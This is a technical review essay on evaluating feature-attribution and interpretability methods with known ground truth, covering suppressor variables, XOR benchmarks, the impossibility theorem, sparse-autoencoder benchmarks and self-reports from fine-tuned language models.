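A feature can be necessary to a model even if it has no relation of its own to the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, a second records only the interference, x₂ = d, and the outcome is s. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) explains that the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor's reading contains no information about s by itself, but it lets the model cancel the interference. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

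If s and d are independent with variance 1, explained variance gives these importances:

| Target | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 |

A model can put weight on the suppressor even when it is trained correctly. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a two-feature classification problem in which the best possible linear model must give the suppressor a non-zero weight whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. If the noise has equal variance in both features and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −0.8 times that of the informative feature.

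*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), the best-known benchmark for this problem, has sets of 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels that contain Tetris-like T-shaped or L-shaped pieces. In some tasks a model has to tell the two pieces apart. In an XOR task, one class has both pieces lighter or both darker than the background, and the other has one lighter and one darker piece. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a piece can help a model subtract the noise from a pixel inside it, even though only the pieces' pixels count as important.

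Clark, Wilming and Haufe tested sixteen importance methods on three types of model. In most cases, the methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter outperformed nearly all of them in the XOR task and in a task where the pieces moved and rotated. The filter has no access to the model, so a high score shows only that a map marks the piece, not what the model used. They acknowledge that a model may correctly rely on only some of the piece's pixels. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a later platform that collects such benchmarks and adds a measure for this case, the share of the total attribution that falls on the piece. A map of only the pixels the model used gets the maximum score, but so does a map that marks a single arbitrary pixel of the piece.

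Researchers have tried two ways of keeping suppressors out of explanations. In one, Gjølbye and colleagues convert the weights of a linear approximation to the model into covariances between each feature and the approximation's output. For the two sensors, this turns weights of 1 and −1 into covariances of 1 and 0. Their method, PatternLocal, does this using the cases near the one being explained, and it outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS. They also derive a score of exactly 0 for a suppressor in an XOR example, but the derivation uses the covariances of the whole distribution, which change when nearby cases get more weight. If the two sensors' variables are normally distributed and the weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are in the ratio 2 to −1, so the suppressor still gets half the importance of the informative sensor.

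The other approach is whitening, which transforms the features before training so that they are uncorrelated. Clark and colleagues tried five such transformations with sixteen methods on small XAI-TRIS images. Three of the transformations brought the average scores almost back to the level for independent noise, although the gains varied between methods. The sensor example suggests why whitening only partly solves the problem. A standard form of whitening replaces x₁ and x₂ with (2x₁ − x₂)/√5 and (3x₂ − x₁)/√5. To recover the signal, a model must weight these in the ratio 2 to −1, so the second feature still matters. It now contains some of the signal and is no longer a suppressor, but an image of the importance scores would show its score at the position of x₂, which recorded only interference.

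The argument for giving suppressors no importance is that people may misread explanations that highlight them. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A doctor who sees both regions highlighted may conclude that the disease involves both. But the model does use the probe. An engineer who removed it because of a zero score would make the predictions worse, and anyone checking the system for weak points needs to know that a faulty probe could change a diagnosis. Gjølbye and colleagues want explanations both to be faithful to the model and to give suppressors no importance, but these aims conflict when the model depends on a suppressor.

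Calling the suppressor's score a false positive is therefore justified if the target is marginal importance, but not if it is conditional or Shapley importance. XAI-TRIS cannot use marginal importance alone, because in an XOR problem the informative features have no individual relation to the outcome either. Its rule also includes features associated with the outcome "by construction", so the answer depends on how someone describes the data.

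For example, suppose the signal s and the interference d are independent fair bits, the first sensor records s XOR d, and the second records d. The outcome s is then the XOR of the two sensors, and the table has the same four equally common rows as the ordinary XOR dataset. Both features cause the outcome in the ordinary dataset, but here the second feature is pure noise. No method that receives only the table and a model trained on it can tell which process produced the data.

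A tester can make the suppressor's role less extreme by letting the interference occur in only 10% of cases. The exact dataset then needs twenty rows, and each value of s has nine rows without interference and one with it. The first sensor alone is right 90% of the time, which gives it a Berkelmans-Pries dependency of 0.8, and the suppressor alone has a dependency of 0. Their Shapley importances are 0.9 and 0.1. A method that measures marginal importance should therefore give the suppressor a score of 0, but a method that claims to compute Shapley values is off by 0.1 if it gives that score.

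## What results on small datasets say about large models

The exact datasets of Pries and colleagues have only a few features. A language model can take in thousands of words at once, and nobody can list every possible text with its probability, so a fixed draw isn't feasible for such a model. People who apply the results of small tests to large models usually argue that if a method gives wrong answers to an easy problem with a known solution, nobody should trust its answers to a hard problem whose solution is unknown.

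*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to methods that search a network for the parts that perform a task. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applies it to methods that split a network's internal activity into separate concepts, and *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) applies it to LIME, SHAP and similar methods.

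### The argument from easy to hard cases

The argument needs three premises:

1. The method's answer on the small case was wrong by the method's own target.
2. The difficulty that caused the error also occurs in the large case.
3. The method copes with that difficulty no better in the large case.

The first premise excludes many of the failures Pries and colleagues counted, because in those cases the methods reported scores in different units or estimated a different quantity.

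The second premise is false if the small case has a peculiarity of its own. For example, AdaBoost probably failed on the exact XOR table because of a perfect tie, which real data rarely contain. The networks in InterpBench have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to follow known programs perfectly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the small gradients explain the poor results of two gradient-based methods, which may therefore do better on ordinary networks.

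The third premise can be false for methods designed for large networks with many overlapping concepts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns a long list of directions and expresses each of another network's internal activations as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. A model of XOR has too few concepts for this to be useful. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their tests for the same reason.

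Which of two datasets is easier can also depend on the method being tested. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. In the simpler version, all directions were equally common. In the more realistic version, a few were common and most were rare. The TopK type recovered 99.9% of the directions in the simple version and 43% in the realistic one. BatchTopK did better on the realistic version, where it recovered 7–9% of the directions, than on the simple one, where it recovered 3 of the 3,200. Testing BatchTopK only on the simple version would have underestimated its performance on the realistic one, although 7–9% is still poor.

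Extending a result from a small dataset to a large model is safest when the large model contains the small function. Suppose a large model is the sum of a small function f(x₁, x₂) and any function g of a million other features, and all the features are independent. SHAP's value function for the model is then the sum of the value functions for f and g. Shapley values are also additive, and x₁ contributes nothing to g, so x₁ has the same exact score as it would in f alone. If f is the four-row table of Létoffé and colleagues, x₁ alone determines what f contributes to the large model but still scores 0, no matter how many features g has. This derivation does not show how often training produces such a function.

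A failure on a small case refutes the claim that the method works on every model, even when the second or third premise is in doubt. Someone who wants to use the method on a large model then needs a separate reason to trust it there. Repeating the small test without the peculiarity, as with the slightly unbalanced XOR table described earlier, can provide one.

### How errors grow with difficulty

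Conversely, passing an easy test shows that a method can be trusted on a hard case only if its performance does not drop as the cases get harder. Two older studies measured how performance changes.

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas in 2023 and used them as models. One of their examples is

$$F(x)=x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+\frac{x_4}{x_1}$$

with two further features that the formula ignores. Each formula is a sum of terms, and the value of a term is the correct contribution of the features in it. SHAP has no score for the pair of x₁ and x₄, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up the scores of features that share a term and compare the sums. This makes the test lenient, because it does not check how a method divides credit between interacting features. XGBoost's split of 1 and 0 for XOR would pass.

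The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME failed to explain many of the models, and the large ones it did explain were relatively simple, which is the only reason it seemed to improve with more features.

SHAP was the most accurate method, both on the formulas and on models of four real datasets. On the real datasets, its cosine distance from the correct contributions was at most 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.962 for the other methods. SHAPR did worse than ordinary SHAP, whereas Liu and colleagues had found the opposite, probably in part because the two studies define the correct contributions differently. For a model f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), ordinary SHAP gives x₁ a score of f₁(x₁) minus its average, which matches Carmichael and Scheirer's definition, while SHAPR gives some of the credit to correlated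 features.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022), the difficulty comes from the model's reasoning rather than the number of features. Saliency methods score the pixels of an image. Each test image has the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also have a large box (10 × 10 pixels), a small box (4 × 4 pixels) or both, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The labels follow one of seven rules. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one complex rule, the label depends on the large box when the small box is present, and on the letter when the small box is absent. Kim and colleagues could generate new images of every combination to check that a network had learned the intended rule.

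Of the ten saliency methods tested, most marked the right objects reasonably well on average for the simple rules. For the five complex rules, no method reached an average overlap of 0.5, the threshold for a correct answer. (Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover.) The maps for different rules also looked alike, so a user could not have told from them which rule a network followed. With natural backgrounds, the results were similar but generally worse.

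The overlap measure causes some of the difficulty. If a network recognized the large box by its outline, a map marking exactly the 36 pixels of that outline would fail because its overlap with the box would be only 0.36.

The TopK autoencoder's drop from 99.9% to 43% is more recent evidence that a nearly perfect result can depend on one simplifying assumption. None of these studies reports a rank correlation between methods' performance on synthetic tasks and on real ones, which would be the most direct evidence of whether rankings from small tests carry over.

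### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Even a method with exactly correct scores can be useless for some purposes on large models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output for the case minus the model's average output over a baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

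A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a model has one feature x, the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the case to explain is x = 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0) minus the average output. Consider three models:

$$f(x)=s\,x-3.125\,\max(|x|-0.2,\,0),\qquad s=1,\;0\;\text{or}\;-1$$

All three models output 0 at x = 0 and −3.125 × 0.32 = −1 on average, so x scores 1 in each. But within 0.2 of x = 0, raising x raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. A loan applicant who knew only the score could not tell whether a slightly higher income would help.

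The theorem generalizes this under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take any value in an interval around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this assumption, but linear models do not.

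Suppose a user wants to use the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has. The user's *sensitivity* is the guaranteed probability of a correct answer when the model has the first behaviour, and the *specificity* is the guaranteed probability when it has the second. Under the two assumptions, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and deciding by coin flip already gives a total of 1.

This guarantee concerns the worst models in the class, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but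 all methods were near chance on images.

The theorem does not undermine small exact benchmarks. Its proof does not cover the XOR table because a binary feature has no other values near the case, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. The tester also knows the benchmark's function, so there are no other candidate models to confuse it with. The theorem applies even without estimation error, since the score of 1 in the example is exactly what SHAP's definition requires. A program could therefore pass every exact test of SHAP's definition and still not show how a large model responds to a small change.

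For that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model. If the output can change no faster than the feature, their formula for detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one feature gives

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\times0.01}{0.05}\Bigr)^5\approx0.92$$

so five evaluations are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. With ten features, they need about 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%.

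*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, that a linear attribution cannot model even functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. Small test cases are well suited to exposing this failure because it can occur in simple models.

### Known programs inside transformers

Researchers have also tried to create tests with known answers that are closer to large models. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, they start from a known program. The "features" to score are then the network's internal components and the connections between them, and the correct answer for each is whether it belongs to the program.

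Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The program is exact by construction, but the network is very different from a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and each concept has its own space. A method tuned on such networks could rely on the zeros.

Gupta and colleagues instead train ordinary-looking transformers to follow 85 Tracr programs and one procedure from the literature, which completes sentences with the right person's name. During training, they replace a component's value on one input with its value on another. Suppose a program computes 3x and then adds 2, so its output for x = 1 is 5. If the component that computes 3x is given its value for x = 4, the output should change to 14, and training penalizes the network if it doesn't. Training also swaps the values of components that have no role in the program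 and penalizes any change in the output. Without this second penalty, networks passed the first check while those components still did part of the computation.

The main 16 networks passed both checks on every example in a random validation sample. The target program is exact, but each network's agreement with it was measured on sampled inputs. That agreement also depends on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the program affected the output, possibly because they contribute a constant that swapping preserves and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

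The benchmark detected differences between methods that an earlier comparison could not. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, found the programs significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can mask (p ≈ 0.0004). A method based on integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. The networks' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, but each network is tiny and performs a single task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks.

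### Known directions for sparse autoencoders

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial data in place of a language model's internal activity. Their standard benchmark has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the directions form hierarchies. For example, the direction for "golden retriever" can be active only if the one for "dog" is. The directions and their activity are known exactly, but each autoencoder trains on 200 million randomly drawn examples. The results for most types of autoencoder hardly varied over five repetitions.

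The best autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when its best-matching direction was active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activity contained the necessary information. Autoencoders have a harder task because they must find the directions without labels. One type, Matching Pursuit, reproduced the activity best but recovered the directions poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the directions more tightly, its reproduction improved while its recovery got worse. On a real model, where only the reproduction can be measured, researchers would have seen only the improvement.

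SynthSAEBench calls its benchmark a lower-bound test because concepts are straight directions by construction, as sparse autoencoders assume. In other respects, the benchmark may be harder than a real model. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how much they overlap, so these settings are guesses. The choice of settings matters, and the amount of overlap differs between datasets. Korznikov and colleagues place 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which gives a direction and its nearest neighbour an average cosine similarity of about 0.36. In SynthSAEBench, the average is 0.15.

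Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the claim that their results transfer by listing five patterns from real language models that reappear in the benchmark. For example, Matching Pursuit has poor recovery but good reproduction in both. These matches make the artificial data more credible, but they are weaker evidence than a rank correlation would be, because the researchers could choose which patterns to compare.

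In a later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the same kind of data serves to test the benchmarks that researchers use on real models, where the true directions are unknown. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types and compared three benchmark scores with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones:

- *Sparse probing* measures how well a few of the autoencoder's outputs predict whether a concept is present.
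- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the outputs most relevant to one concept and checks that only the classifier for that concept gets worse.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) switches off outputs to remove a known bias from a classifier.

The table gives rank correlations with the true quality when each benchmark uses few or many outputs.

| Benchmark | Few outputs | Many outputs |
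|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16), combined concepts | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| TPP (10 or 500), concepts outside the autoencoder's range | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

The third row is a control, where a good benchmark should show no correlation. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions. SCR with ten outputs ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

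In this case, failures like those on artificial data also occurred with a real model. When Chanin trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, a language model from Google, the TPP and SCR scores with 500 outputs fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

Sparse probing's success on artificial data carried over less well to real language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on such models but kept parts of the autoencoders random, for example by fixing all directions at their random starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. They also came close on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing can therefore rank autoencoders fairly well on artificial data and still give a high score to one that has learned few meaningful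 directions on a real model. Chanin also cautions that the benchmarks that passed his tests may still be wrong on language models.

### Known preferences in language models

The third approach gives a full-sized language model preferences with known weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

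Plunkett and colleagues used the model's own reports as the importance method. They asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute, in a conversation where it made no choices. They also used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights it actually applied. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
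| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used and reports of the original, untuned model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out common sense as the explanation, since the original models could have guessed that people like high ceilings.

The intended weights are known exactly, but the weights the model uses have to be estimated from a limited number of choices. Errors in those estimates lower their measured correlation with the model's reports. If 80% of the variance in the estimates came from real differences in the weights, a measured correlation of 0.54 would correspond to a true one of 0.54/√0.8 ≈ 0.60. Limiting each of the five attributes to two fixed levels could reduce this noise, because there would be only 2⁵ = 32 possible options and 496 pairs, and a tester could put every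 pair to the model. The answers would still only narrow the weights to a range, because a choice shows which option the model prefers but not by how much.

Preferences from fine-tuning are also unlike those a model acquires in ordinary training, so Plunkett and colleagues tested 100 new characters for which they had set no preferences. The models' reports for these characters could only be compared with estimated preferences. Training on correct reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models look inward in any sense, since fine-tuning on choices may also have taught them to give matching reports. The experiment also covers only weighted sums of five attributes, so it does not test whether a model could report an interaction like XOR.

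Goel, Kim and colleagues use a related design in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). They make many labelled changes to a model's weights and train an add-on that lets an altered model describe in words how it has changed. In two proof-of-concept settings, the models accurately described their hidden behaviours and newly learned knowledge.

### Correct scores and useful scores

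People use importance scores to make decisions, but a correct score may not improve a decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Shapley variants, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, with or without an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

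The table includes five of the variants. The second column shows the share of cases in which the study's fast approximation gave the same top feature as a slower reference calculation. The other columns are odds ratios. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Replacement for a missing feature | Same top feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
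|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Independent draws from each column | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values from cases altered to change the prediction | 0.53 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with selected model outputs | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the uncertainty is considerable. An odds ratio of 1.04 with the reported standard error of 0.20 is compatible with a true ratio of up to about 1.5, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 86%.

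The usual benchmark scores did not predict which explanations participants found clear. Replacing missing features with zero scored best on a test that removes the top features first, but participants rated its explanations the least clear. The variant in the last row scored best on the opposite test, which adds the top features first, and participants found its explanations confusing too. These benchmarks have no known correct scores, so the study does not test whether success on exact datasets would predict usefulness any better.

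Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between variants to their definitions, not to approximation error. That is doubtful for the two variants with matches of 0.63 and 0.53, because their explanations often had a different top feature from their own reference. Those two variants raised participants' confidence the most.
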